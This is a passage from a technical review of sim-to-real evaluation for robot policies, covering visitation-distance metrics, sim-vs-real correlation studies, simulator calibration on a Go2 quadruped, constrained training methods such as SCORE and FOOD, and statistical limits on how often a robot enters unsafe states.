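Qian and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.92 between sensitivity and real success. This matches the rank correlation of their ten results, but the ordinary correlation is −0.76. A standard realism score for single images stayed about the same throughout, so it couldn't have predicted the failures.

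However, the correlation between sensitivity and the performance gap is only 0.03. The gap widened at first because the policies still succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot. It then narrowed because the simulator became so confusing that the policies failed there too. A measure can therefore predict real success well and still not predict the performance gap.

Qian and colleagues explain mathematically why a small mismatch did little harm. Suppose a policy multiplies the probe's distance from the target by 0.8 at each step in simulation. A mismatch that grows with the probe's movement adds to this factor. If it adds 0.1, the probe still approaches the target, but more slowly. If it adds 0.3, the factor exceeds 1 and the probe is no longer guaranteed to reach the target. A mismatch that doesn't depend on movement only makes the final position less precise.

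The sensitivity at which policies started to fail also varied between simulators. In a second experiment, where a neural network generated the images, policies succeeded in all 100 real trials at a sensitivity of 133 but failed almost every time at 263. In a version of that simulator with fresh random noise in every frame, success fell to 55% at a sensitivity of only 51. A tester therefore can't apply a safe threshold from one simulator to another.

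Each condition in these experiments had its own simulator and policy, so the results better support using visitation distance to choose between simulators than between policies trained in the same simulator. Dao and Fern likewise use visitation distance to choose simulator settings, because they treat the long-run distribution of states as a signature of the robot's dynamics.

### Comparing outcomes instead of states

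The main alternative is to run several policies in both environments and check whether their scores agree. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) introduced the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC), which is the ordinary correlation between the policies' simulated and real scores. If the SRCC is close to 1, an improvement in simulation usually means an improvement in reality.

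"Sim2Real Predictivity: Does Evaluation in Simulation Predict Real-World Performance?" tested nine policies that steered a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, to given points in a room with cardboard obstacles. It compared 405 trials in the real room, which took 40.5 hours, with 405 in a simulated copy made from a scan of the room. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely.

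One reason was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, while the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. The researchers turned off sliding and tried 11 levels of random error in the simulated robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844. For a score that also rewarded short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

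Kadian and colleagues chose these settings using the same nine policies, so the correlation might be lower for new ones. They also suggest that their model of the robot's random movement errors was wrong, since the simulator predicted best without it. Comparing visited states would probably have revealed the sliding more directly, because the simulated robot kept moving where the real one had stopped.

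Robot-arm researchers have adopted the same approach. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) also reports the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV). For each policy, the tester finds the other policies that the simulator misranks relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate. MMRV is the average of these values, so swapping two nearly equal policies raises it only slightly. The paper's simulator, SIMPLER, predicted real performance better than the usual test without simulation, which measures how closely a policy's actions match recorded ones.

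A high correlation between simulated and real results depends on reproducing the real test conditions in simulation. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between a general simulated benchmark and real robots, but 0.895 once the simulation copied the real set-up. Zhang, Sha and colleagues reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 on their three tasks with the plush toy, the rope and the T-shaped block. When they stopped matching the colours to the real camera, the correlation for pushing the block fell from 0.915 to 0.529. With less accurate physics, the correlation fell from 0.944 to 0.694 for the toy but hardly changed for the block.

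Correlations can also be high while the simulated scores are wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, yet the correlations with reality were 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks. The simulator also ranked the three policies correctly, but a random ranking would have been right one time in six.

The correlation also depends on which policies are compared. Adding a few that always fail can make it high even if the simulator can't distinguish between the good ones. *Tacinf* (2026) repeats its calculation without two policies that never succeeded and still finds a correlation of 0.961. If all the policies are about equally good, chance differences may make the correlation low even though every simulated score is nearly right.

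*RoboWorld* (2026) has one of the strongest results, a correlation of 0.989 between scores in a learned video simulator and a public ranking of eight policies on real robots. But a simulator that predicts one score well may not predict another. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), the correlation was 0.91 for task success and only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations, across twelve combinations of policy and test condition.

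A policy can also reach the same outcome in different ways. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that succeeded in all real trials and 80% of simulated ones on one task, but behaved differently in the two settings. A visitation distance could detect this difference, while comparing success rates would show only a 20-point gap. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) treats agreement in success rates and in trajectories as separate measures.

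### Which simulator ranks policies best

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using the same five policies, which take camera images and written instructions as input. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials on nine tasks. They changed the lighting, the layout, the instructions or the objects, and compared the policies' simulated and real rankings under each kind of change. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

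The simulators that ranked policies more accurately also showed more realistically which changes hurt performance most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt it most and visual changes least. REALM reproduced this order, but VLA-Arena overstated the effect of layout. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in reality. The reasoning behind matching visitation is similar, but they compared success rates rather than visited states, and three simulators are too few to establish a general rule.

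After the policies were trained briefly on data from REALM, the simulator's average rank correlation with reality rose to 0.875. The REALM paper attributes this to the policies adapting to the simulator's appearance, which had partly hidden their true abilities. It also warns that too much of this training can make policies memorize fixed movements.

A similar study could test visitation distance directly by running perhaps 30 policies of varying quality in several simulators and on the robot, and recording the states visited as well as the scores. The researchers would check whether the distance predicts the performance gap better than the simulated return alone does. Many groups that compare success rates already run the necessary trials, so the main extra work would be saving comparable logs.

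### Correcting simulated trials with paired real ones

A tester who only needs to know one policy's real performance can use the paired correction of Badithela and colleagues, mentioned earlier:

estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator makes it less precise. Let ρ be the correlation between the real and simulated scores across the pairs. If both have the same variance σ², the variance of their difference is

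σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2(1 − ρ)σ²

This is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, the tester would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator and averaging the real scores.

Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 different objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone.

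A second policy had a correlation of 0.59 when tested from four starting positions, and the method again gave a narrower interval than the real trials alone. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer helped. The simulation results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones, but they did not predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy positions.

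This correlation is between trials of a single policy, so it can be low even when the SRCC, which compares policies, is high. In a related result from Ariq and Ahmad, their learned simulator ranked the policies on the running task almost perfectly, but its errors for two policies started from the same state had an average correlation of only 0.007. Matching the starting states therefore barely made the comparison more precise, because the policies soon reached different states, where the simulator made different errors. On the walking task, the error correlation fell from 0.164 to 0.024 as the MMD between the policies' visited states increased.

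Other papers also combine real and simulated trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired correction to tests of fine manipulation. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that keeps the confidence interval valid even if the tester checks it after every trial and stops early. The method has so far been demonstrated on synthetic examples.

Paired trials are usually better than a visitation distance for judging one policy by one score, because they estimate real performance directly, while the distance only limits how far real performance can be from the simulated value. The distance is more useful when the tester wants to cover several reward functions or find where the behaviour differs. Like the distance, the paired correction needs rechecking whenever the policy or the test conditions change, as *Physical AI* notes.

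### Transfer without a match

A policy can work well in reality even when the states it visits there don't closely match those it visits in simulation. With domain randomization, for example, the states pooled from all versions of the simulator can't be expected to match those that one real robot visits.

*An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2021) describes the assumption behind domain randomization, that reality is like one random version of the simulator. A tester can check this by running the fixed policy separately in, for example, 50 versions and measuring the distances between the states it visits in each, using as much data from each version as from the robot. If the robot's states are no farther from those in the versions than the versions' states are from one another, the assumption is plausible. If they are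 much farther away, the policy may still transfer, but the randomization gives less reason to expect it.

A simpler simulator can produce better policies than a more detailed one. *Rethinking Sim2Real* tested this for visual navigation with two simulators and three quadruped robots, and found that adding fidelity didn't help. A simple simulator can run faster, which allows more training, and it has fewer inaccurate details for a policy to exploit. But it may leave out signals such as joint torques, and a distance based on those signals would then be large or impossible to compute.

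Sadek and colleagues moved navigation policies from simulation to a LoCoBot without adapting them. They tested the policies in a nineteenth-century castle and a modern office building, on routes the robot also followed in simulation. The table gives the success rates.

| Training | Castle, simulated | Castle, real | Offices, simulated | Offices, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans of many other buildings | 73% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
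| A scan of the test building | 100% | 73% | 70% | 80% |
| Other buildings, then the test building | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

In the castle, the policy that did worst in simulation did best in reality. In the offices, the same kind of policy had a perfect score in simulation and the worst score in reality. The castle had only 11 routes and the offices 10, so chance could explain some of these reversals. The policy with both kinds of training transferred well to both buildings, and Sadek and colleagues suggest that training in many simulated buildings was the reason.

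A mismatch matters even when the policy does well in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator whose policies do well in reality is still a problem if its scores don't correlate with real ones. Engineers then can't tell whether a change that helps in simulation will improve or worsen performance on the robot, so they have to test every change on the hardware.

The meaning of a mismatch between simulated and real state visits depends on the policy's real return. If the return is good, the policy works despite the simulator's errors, and the tester can keep it but distrust the simulator's predictions for the next policy. If nobody has measured the return yet, a mismatch is a reason to run more real trials before relying on the simulated score. If the return has fallen, the tester can start looking for the cause in the states and signals that differ most.

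## Finding the cause of a mismatch and correcting it

A large distance between the states visited in simulation and in reality can have many causes. For example, a weak knee motor, a slippery floor or a badly calibrated sensor could each make a robot lean to one side. To separate such causes, the tester can compare the logs one signal at a time, then compare them by time since the start of each run, and then replay the recorded real actions in the simulator. The log comparisons come first because they require no new runs.

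### Comparing one signal at a time

The tester computes the distance for each signal and compares it with that signal's noise floor. If the knees stand out on all four legs, the simulator's model of the knee motor is probably wrong. If only one knee does, that leg may have a worn part.

Actions and positions tell the tester more together than apart. On many robots the action is a target for each joint, and a controller sets the motor torque to K_p × (target − position) − K_d × speed. When a joint turns at a steady speed v, this torque balances the friction F, the damping D and the load g from gravity, so

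target − position = [ F × sign(v) + (K_d + D) × v + g ] / K_p

The tester can plot this gap against speed for both logs. Extra friction in the real joint widens the gap by a fixed amount, whichever way the joint moves. Extra damping widens it more at higher speeds. An extra load shifts it in the same direction whichever way the joint moves. With K_p = 60 N·m per radian, 3 N·m of extra friction widens the gap by 0.05 radians.

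Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColiseum*, used a similar idea to calibrate a simulated seven-joint arm. They moved the real joints at constant speed to estimate friction and damping, then back and forth in sine waves to estimate the effective inertia of the motors. They fit the link masses last, using more complex motion. Fitting everything at once would have let errors in friction and inertia offset each other and go unnoticed.

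In a walking robot, feedback spreads the effects of a fault to healthy joints. A weak rear knee tilts the body, and the policy responds with all four legs, so the largest distance between simulation and reality may appear in a joint that works correctly. The faulty joint should deviate first, so comparing when each joint starts to deviate helps identify it.

### Comparing by time since the start

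The tester lines up the runs by time since the command and computes the distances for each short interval. A difference before the robot moves comes from the starting pose or a sensor. If the pose was wrong, the difference usually fades as the gait settles, but a sensor offset stays.

A difference that appears as soon as the joints move, before any foot leaves the ground or lands, suggests an error in how the simulator models the motors or a delay. Aljalbout and colleagues list jerky, delayed or unstable movement, especially at high speed, as typical symptoms of a poor actuator model. A difference that suddenly grows when a foot lands suggests an error in how the simulator models contact.

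*Physical AI* warns that if two sensors' clocks disagree while the robot moves, this can look like a mistake in the measured positions of the sensors. Repeating the motion at half speed distinguishes the two, because it halves an error caused by timing but doesn't change a fixed offset.

Each run supplies only one sample per time step, so with 64 simulated runs, 64 real runs and 20 bins, chance alone would give an average total variation distance of about 0.32. A one-dimensional Wasserstein distance or a comparison of averages is more practical, and shuffling whole runs still gives a valid test.

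For a robot arm, splitting runs by task phase makes more sense. Kappel, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline*, replayed 200 simulated cube-pushing runs on a real Franka arm. The average deviation from the simulated path was almost the same during reaching (0.90 cm) and pushing (0.96 cm), but the largest deviation averaged 2.77 cm during reaching and 3.30 cm during pushing. They attribute the increase during pushing to contact effects such as the cube's mass and the table's friction, which they had not measured, but add that the arm may also follow its path less accurately near the table.

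### Replaying the recorded actions

A replay starts the simulator in the recorded starting state and feeds it the logged actions. The policy doesn't run, so a faulty observation can't affect the simulated motion. If the replay matches the real motion but the policy's own simulated runs don't, the policy is probably receiving different observations in the two environments. If the replay differs from the real motion, the physics or the starting state is wrong.

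Repeating the test with the real robot on a stand shows whether the mismatch comes from contact with the ground. The robot's feet are in the air, so there are no footfalls to simulate, and any remaining error must come from the motors, the joints or the masses of the limbs.

| Cause | Signals that differ | When the difference appears | Result of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | One sensor's readings, and the actions that depend on them | Often before the robot moves | Motion matches apart from the sensor's own error |
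| Actuation | Gap between target and position in particular joints | When the joints start to move | Differs even on a stand |
| Contact | Body motion and the joints that carry weight | At a footfall or when an object is touched | Matches on a stand but not on the floor |
| Start state | Many signals at once | At the start, then fades | Matches after the starting pose is corrected |

Real faults can overlap, so a pattern in this table is a reason to run a specific test and not yet a diagnosis.

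### Where replay misleads

Replaying a walking robot's recorded actions in simulation soon becomes meaningless if the replay is long. Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, explain that the simulator reaches a different state from the one for which the policy chose each action. Letting the policy choose new actions avoids this, but the result then depends on both the policy's reactions and the simulator's errors. To measure the accuracy of the dynamics alone, they therefore restart the simulator from the true state at every step. Kappel and colleagues consider replay meaningful only for slow tasks in which momentum hardly matters.

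A joint controller can also hide errors in the simulated physics, because it pulls the joint back to its target even when the simulated friction is wrong. Yin and colleagues therefore report errors in torque as well as position. For the fourth joint of their arm, the position error was smaller at constant speed than in complex motion (0.07 versus 0.20 degrees), but the torque error was larger (0.66 versus 0.42 N·m), so a tester who checked only positions would have missed the larger torque error.

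Small errors in the starting pose can also change the result of a replay. *R2S-Eval* (2026) notes that they may alter the moment of contact and make a successful real run fail in simulation. Its software shifts the objects by up to 1 cm, rotates them, and retries the replay up to eight times, stopping if it succeeds. This is reasonable for producing usable simulated runs, but it would be a lenient test of the simulator. If each attempt independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 83% of the time.

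### Correcting the simulator

If the diagnosis points to something measurable, such as a mass or a delay, the tester should measure it. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), precisely identifying the robot's masses and inertias is often the most effective first step. Friction inside a gearbox is harder to measure directly, so engineers usually search for simulator settings that make simulated runs resemble real ones.

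Dao and Fern did this for the Go2. They used CMA-ES, the search method from the Spot study, to find simulator settings that minimized the averaged one-dimensional Wasserstein distance described earlier. For each set of settings it generated, they ran the same policy in 64 new simulated rollouts and computed the distance. They then retrained the policy in the simulator with the smallest distance.

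They compared three kinds of correction:

- *Fixed parameters.* The search sets friction and armature (the inertia that a motor's rotor adds to its joint) for the hips, thighs and calves, six numbers in all.
- *Action correction.* A small neural network for each joint adds an offset to the policy's target, 50 times a second.
- *Torque correction.* A network of the same size adds a torque to the controller's output at every simulation step, so it can also represent fast effects inside the motor.

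Each network receives the last three joint positions and velocities. If it receives data from only its own joint, it has 97 adjustable weights, for a total of 1,164 across twelve joints.

### Recovering six known parameters

In the test described earlier, with six known friction and armature values, Dao and Fern used a second simulator (the target) in place of the real robot. The table gives the average error over the six parameters at each of the three noise levels.

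| Random torque (standard deviation) | Distribution matching | Time-aligned matching, same signals | Time-aligned matching with true body position and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N·m | 8.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| 2.5 N·m | 8.3% | 40.7% | 15.6% |
| 5 N·m | 18.7% | 86.3% | 37.8% |

Most of distribution matching's advantage at the highest noise level comes from calf friction, which every method estimated worst. The error for calf friction was 47% with distribution matching, 363% with time-aligned matching of the same signals, and 179% with time-aligned matching of the true body state. Without that parameter, the average errors would be 13%, 31% and 10%, so time-aligned matching of the true body state would be slightly more accurate than distribution matching. The paper gives only one result per setting, so part of the difference may be luck in the search. Distribution matching still did far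 better than time-aligned matching of the same signals, the only other method tested that an ordinary robot's sensors would allow.

### Why the correction has to suit the fault

When only friction and armature were wrong, policies retrained with the six-parameter correction performed about as well as one retrained directly in the target simulator. Policies retrained with the neural networks at best matched the original policy, although the networks were far more flexible. Dao and Fern explain that the search had too many weights to adjust and tended to settle on networks that changed very little.

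The result reversed when they attached a virtual spring to the right rear calf joint. A spring's torque depends on the joint's position, whereas friction depends on the direction of motion and armature on acceleration, so no setting of friction or armature can push a stationary joint back towards its resting angle. The search found no useful relation between these parameters and the cost, and kept widening the range of values it tried. Policies retrained in the resulting simulators did much worse than the original. The networks could represent the spring because they receive the joint's position, and with distribution matching, a policy retrained once matched one trained in the target simulator.

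If a search keeps widening, or stops with a mismatch well above the noise floor, the simulator probably needs a different kind of correction. A flexible correction is worth trying only after a simple one has failed.

These tests also show a danger in fitting a simulator to single steps. When the researchers reset the simulator to the true state after every step, the networks learned corrections that went wrong over longer runs, and some retrained policies were worse than the original. Resetting every 20 steps mostly avoided this. Single-step comparisons can help locate a fault, but a tester should check any repair over longer stretches.

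### Results on the real Go2

For the hardware test, Dao and Fern tied a real spring of unknown stiffness to the right rear leg. They collected 64 four-second runs, just over four minutes of data, and fitted a torque correction for the affected joint. They then gave the original and retrained policies constant commands for four seconds and measured by hand where the robot ended up. The table shows the larger of the forward and sideways errors.

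| Command | Original position error | Retrained position error | Original heading error | Retrained heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, 1 m/s | 2.00 m | 0.25 m | 40° | 0° |
| Backward, 1 m/s | 2.18 m | 0.4 m | 6° | 8° |
| Sideways (+y), 1 m/s | Failed | 0.21 m | Failed | 22° |
| Sideways (−y), 1 m/s | 0.90 m | 0.49 m | 6° | 13° |
| Turning (+) | 0.12 m | 0.05 m | 3° | 0° |
| Turning (−) | 0.22 m | 0.17 m | 11° | 5° |

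The paper lists the retrained backward error as 4 m, almost certainly a misprint for 0.4 m, because the text gives the worst remaining drift as about 0.4 m. The sideways error is slightly larger, at 0.49 m. Heading got worse for two of the commands, but measurement error of about 5 cm is far too small to explain the overall improvement.

The retrained policy could also walk sideways at 1 m/s in the direction where the original had failed. The data contained slower sideways walking, which was apparently enough. The method had no such data for backward walking because of Digit's falls, mentioned earlier.

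In a second experiment, an unmodified Go2 walked on its hind legs. Its worst drift was 1.2 m forward during a sideways command, and retraining reduced this to 0.2 m. For one turning command, drift increased from about 3 cm to 25 cm after retraining. Dao and Fern did not test a policy retrained for equally long in the uncorrected simulator, so extra training may account for some of the improvement. This explanation is less plausible for the spring, which the uncorrected simulator lacked.

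### What joint history can't predict

A spring always follows the same law, so a network can learn that law from recent positions, but the joint readings may give no sign of a loose load's next collision. Yao and colleagues studied a Go2 carrying a 5 kg ball that rolled around in a box. Their method has the simulator compute what happens next, extracts a compact description of the hidden influence from that outcome, and translates this description into its real-world equivalent.

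In simulated tests with the ball, the method's one-step prediction error was 0.148, compared with 0.298 for a network that relied on history. On the real robot, retraining with 20 minutes of data cut the error in turning speed from 0.25 to 0.18 radians per second, while domain randomization raised it to 0.33. But the simulated robot must carry a ball too, because otherwise the method has no simulated collision to translate.

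### Keeping the policy near states seen in reality

Some simulators are closed products that the tester can't modify, and some faults resist diagnosis. The alternative is to leave the simulator alone and penalize the policy during training for behaviour that the real system hasn't shown. Daoudi and colleagues call their version FOOD, for Few-shOt Off Dynamics. It follows from their lower limit on real return, which improves as the simulated and real transition distributions get closer. At each round, training maximizes

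E over simulated (s, a) of A(s, a) − α × D( ν_sim(new policy) ‖ ν_real(current policy) )

The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. D is a divergence between transition distributions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The procedure is:

1. Train a policy in the simulator.
2. Run it a few times on the real system and record the transitions.
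3. Train a classifier to tell simulated transitions from the recorded ones, and give the policy a second reward for transitions that look real.
4. Continue training in the simulator on both rewards.

The paper's practical formula has a minus sign before the term for the second reward. The sign should be a plus, because the paper defines this reward so that a higher value means a closer match.

Daoudi and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with only five recorded runs each, using a modified simulator in place of reality. They scored each policy on a scale where 0 is the return of a policy trained only in the original simulator and 1 is the return of a policy trained in the modified one. The median score was 0.36 when the penalty used transitions and 0.37 when it used states and actions. Adding random noise to the actions during training scored 0.10, and DARC, a method that uses classifiers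 to change the reward, scored 0.04.

The penalty typically recovered about a third of the lost performance, but noisy actions did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. On a pendulum with altered gravity, penalizing transitions gave a worse return than no adaptation (−2,327 against −1,964), while penalizing states alone gave −485. The researchers chose α separately for each task from a grid of values, and they acknowledge that there is no accurate way to choose it from so little real data. They recommend a value near 1 with the PPO training algorithm. If α is too small, the real data don't affect the policy, and if it is too large, the policy just copies the old runs.

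### How a policy exploits the simulator

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of what such penalties are meant to prevent. A task has five states, and the shortest route to the goal in simulation passes through a state that is a trap in reality. A policy trained to reach the goal quickly will learn that route and then get stuck on the real system.

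The effect on visitation can be extreme. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the policy enters the trap on its first step. In the simulator it leaves on the next step, but in reality it never leaves. The discounted share of time spent in the trap is then 0.0099 in the simulator and 0.99 in reality, so the total variation distance between the two visitation distributions is at least 0.98.

Their experiments with a Franka arm and a four-fingered hand produced the same kind of failure. To push a ball into a goal, a policy trained without constraints learned to strike the table and trap the ball, which worked only with the simulator's contact physics. It succeeded in 91% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones. When screwing in a light bulb, it twisted so hard that it pulled the stand off the table.

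### Limiting the policy to familiar actions

Yu and colleagues argue that penalizing distance from real behaviour also preserves the flaws in that behaviour. If human demonstrators approach a cup slowly nine times out of ten and quickly the other time, a policy that always approaches quickly has a total variation distance of 0.9 from the demonstrations. A strong penalty would prevent this policy, even though the quick approach has already worked on the robot.

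Their method, SCORE, instead limits the policy to the *support* of the real behaviour, meaning every action that the demonstrated policy might take in a given situation, however rarely:

maximize J_sim(π), subject to support(π) ⊆ support(π_base)

Here π_base is a network trained on real demonstrations. It turns the observation and a random input z into an action. SCORE freezes π_base and trains a second network in simulation to choose z instead of drawing it at random. The strict version of SCORE can therefore produce only actions that π_base could have produced. The main version also adds a small correction to each action for precision.

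They tested each method on eight tasks, with 121 real trials in total.

| Method | Average simulated success | Average real success |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on demonstrations | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained training in simulation | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Training with a penalty for leaving the demonstrations (RialTo) | 62.4% | 26.9% |
| Small corrections to the demonstrated policy | 68.3% | 59.5% |
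| SCORE, strict version | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE, main version | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Simulated success was often lower than real success because conditions in the simulated trials were more varied and difficult. SCORE finished tasks 37% faster than the demonstrated policy, compared with 19% for small corrections. This difference fits the argument about slow habits.

SCORE depends heavily on which behaviors the demonstrations contain. A policy trained to grasp bottles occasionally pinched the neck, and SCORE adapted this grasp to pick up a carrot, raising success from 22% to 67%. A policy trained on cups never pinched, and SCORE couldn't make it do so. Demonstrations with mistakes can also help. When 40 of 110 demonstrations of picking up a cube included a miss or a drop followed by another attempt, SCORE reached 100% success, compared with 40% when none did.

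The theory behind SCORE assumes that the simulator correctly ranks all policies that can work in reality, but many simulators don't. It also assumes that choosing familiar actions more often can't lead to behaviour that is impossible in reality. Yu and colleagues say this requires enough data and a margin of safety. That requirement is hard to meet, because a sequence of ten choices that each had a 10% probability has a probability of one in ten billion, so no demonstrator will have shown where it leads. The real trials are better evidence than the theory, but they measured success, not how closely the visited states matched in simulation and in reality.

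### Testing after the distance has been minimized

The smallest distance found in a search is small partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 versions of a simulator all have a true distance of 0.10 from the robot, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The smallest of the 1,000 measurements will be about 0.068. The permutation test doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if nobody chose the simulated runs for their similarity to the real ones.

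More simulated data would reduce the random error, but the search would still overfit to one set of real runs. It can also find the wrong explanation for the mismatch. Yin and colleagues treat their fitted friction and damping values as effective simulator settings rather than measurements of the objects, because errors in geometry, camera position or starting pose can produce similar motion. FOOD has a related problem. It trains the policy to make its simulated transitions resemble the recorded ones, so a small distance between them mainly shows that the training worked.

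A fair test needs data that played no part in the tuning, and the most useful kinds check different things.

*New commands* show whether the correction works outside the motions used to fit it. The tester should reserve entire commands for this test, such as all sideways walking, and not just the last few seconds of each run. Yin and colleagues likewise do not count a later part of the same recording as independent validation.

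Features the search did not use can reveal a simulator that matches for the wrong reason. If the search used joint positions, velocities and actions, the tester can check body speed, motor torque or the timing of footfalls. The drift measurements on the Go2 are good evidence because the cost function contained no information about where the robot ended up. That function also treated each joint separately, so a classifier or MMD on whole rows would be a useful check on coordination between joints.

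Rollouts of the retrained policy matter most because this is the policy people will use, and it can exploit new flaws even in the corrected simulator.

Suppose tuning cuts the distance from 0.30 to 0.05, with a noise floor of 0.04. If the distance on reserved commands is still 0.25, tuning has mostly fitted the simulator to the commands used for tuning. If the distance on reserved commands is 0.06 but the distance for the retrained policy is 0.25, the correction works only for the states the old policy visits, so the next round of tuning should include the retrained policy's runs. Those runs then become tuning data, and the tester has to collect others for the next check.

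## What matching visitation says about safety

A robot can do serious harm in states it occupies only a tiny fraction of the time. A distance between visitation distributions combines differences across all states, so it can be small even if the real robot reaches dangerous states far more often than the simulated one.

### The limit on time in unsafe states

Let U be the set of states that the tester regards as unsafe, such as lying on the ground or moving fast within 10 cm of a person. By the definition of total variation, the simulated and real shares of time in U can't differ by more than that distance:

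d_real(U) ≤ d_sim(U) + TV(d_sim, d_real)

If the simulated robot spends 0.1% of its time in unsafe states and the total variation distance between simulated and real visitation is 0.05, the real robot may spend up to 5.1% of its time in unsafe states, 51 times the simulated share. The same distance limits the loss of return to 5 points out of 100, which many engineers would accept.

To guarantee a real share of at most 0.2%, the tester would need a total variation of 0.001 or less. Measuring a distance that small is hardly practical. With 20 equally likely bins and 6.4 million independent samples from each of two identical distributions, the measured distance would still average about 0.001. To collect that many samples at one every 99 steps, as in the earlier example, the robot would have to walk for about 146 days.

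The KL divergence can give a tighter limit. Merging all states into two groups, safe and unsafe, never increases the divergence. If p is the real share of time in unsafe states and q is the simulated share, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(real ‖ sim)

Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.05 when the KL divergence is 0.005, and that again allows an unsafe share of 5.1%. Calculating the limit directly from the divergence, with q = 0.1%, lowers it to about 0.56%. But the tester has to know the true divergence, and a few rare states that hardly appear in either log can account for much of it.

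A tester also can't tell from a share of time how many runs go wrong. In runs of 1,000 steps, 5.1% is an average of 51 steps per run. The robot might spend about a second off balance in every run, or it might fall at the start of one run in twenty and stay down.

### How much a clean record proves

The simplest alternative is to count failures on the real robot. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

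p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Real runs without a failure | Highest failure rate per run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The length of the runs matters too. Dao and Fern collected 64 four-second rollouts on the Go2, a total of 256 seconds. If failures are equally likely at any moment, seeing none in that time would still be consistent with a rate of 42 failures an hour.

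Road vehicles need far more testing because the failures that matter are so rare. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show statistically that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can then require new evidence. Simulation is the obvious way to get more data, but it creates false confidence if driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, and false alarms if it is harder.

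Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 reported measurements from more than one of four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). They conclude that reducing a discrepancy doesn't by itself show that simulated and physical tests would lead to the same verdict. In the MANIGUARD results for robot arms, for example, the simulator predicted task success well but hardly predicted safety violations at all.

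### Comparing runs that come close to failing

Near misses are more common than failures, so they provide more data. Suppose a robot falls once its body tilts more than 40 degrees, and it never falls in 64 simulated runs or 64 real ones. Its tilt exceeds 20 degrees in 3 of the simulated runs and 12 of the real ones. A permutation test on whole runs gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is fairly good evidence that the simulator understates the risk.

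The overall distance could easily hide this difference. If each of these tilts lasts half a second and each run lasts four seconds, the tilts in the nine extra runs take up only 1.8% of the real robot's time. In a comparison with many bins, a difference that small would be indistinguishable from noise. The tester should choose the 20-degree threshold before looking at the data, because it's easy to find some threshold afterward at which the two sets of runs differ.

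Extrapolating from near misses can underestimate how often a robot falls. If the number of real runs halves with every extra 5 degrees of tilt, about 1.2% of runs should reach 40 degrees. The same rule would give 0.3% in the simulator. However, the halving may not continue. A robot that can recover from 25 degrees but never from 30 will fall much more often than this estimate suggests.

### The chance of ever entering an unsafe state

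Many kinds of harm occur the first time a system enters an unsafe state. For these, the relevant quantity is the *first-entry probability*, the chance that a run reaches an unsafe state at least once. The state distribution doesn't determine this probability. For example, the robot fell twice as often as its simulation but got up twice as fast, so both spent the same share of time on the ground.

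The tester can add a column, like the one described earlier for falls, that switches from 0 to 1 when the robot first enters U and stays at 1. The share of runs with a 1 in the last row estimates the first-entry probability. The tester can compare this share between simulation and reality without choosing bins or a kernel.

A limit on the share of time spent in the unsafe set U gives only a weak limit on the probability that a run ever enters U. Every run that enters U spends at least one step there, so in runs of T steps this probability is at most T times the average share of time in U. With 1,000 steps, even a share of 0.1% allows every run to enter an unsafe state. A limit on one-step error is also weak. By Lobel and Parr's argument, a one-step error of 0.001 still allows the probabilities of entering U in simulation and in reality to differ by up to 63 percentage points over 1,000 steps.

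When entries are too rare to count, the tester can divide the path to failure into stages:

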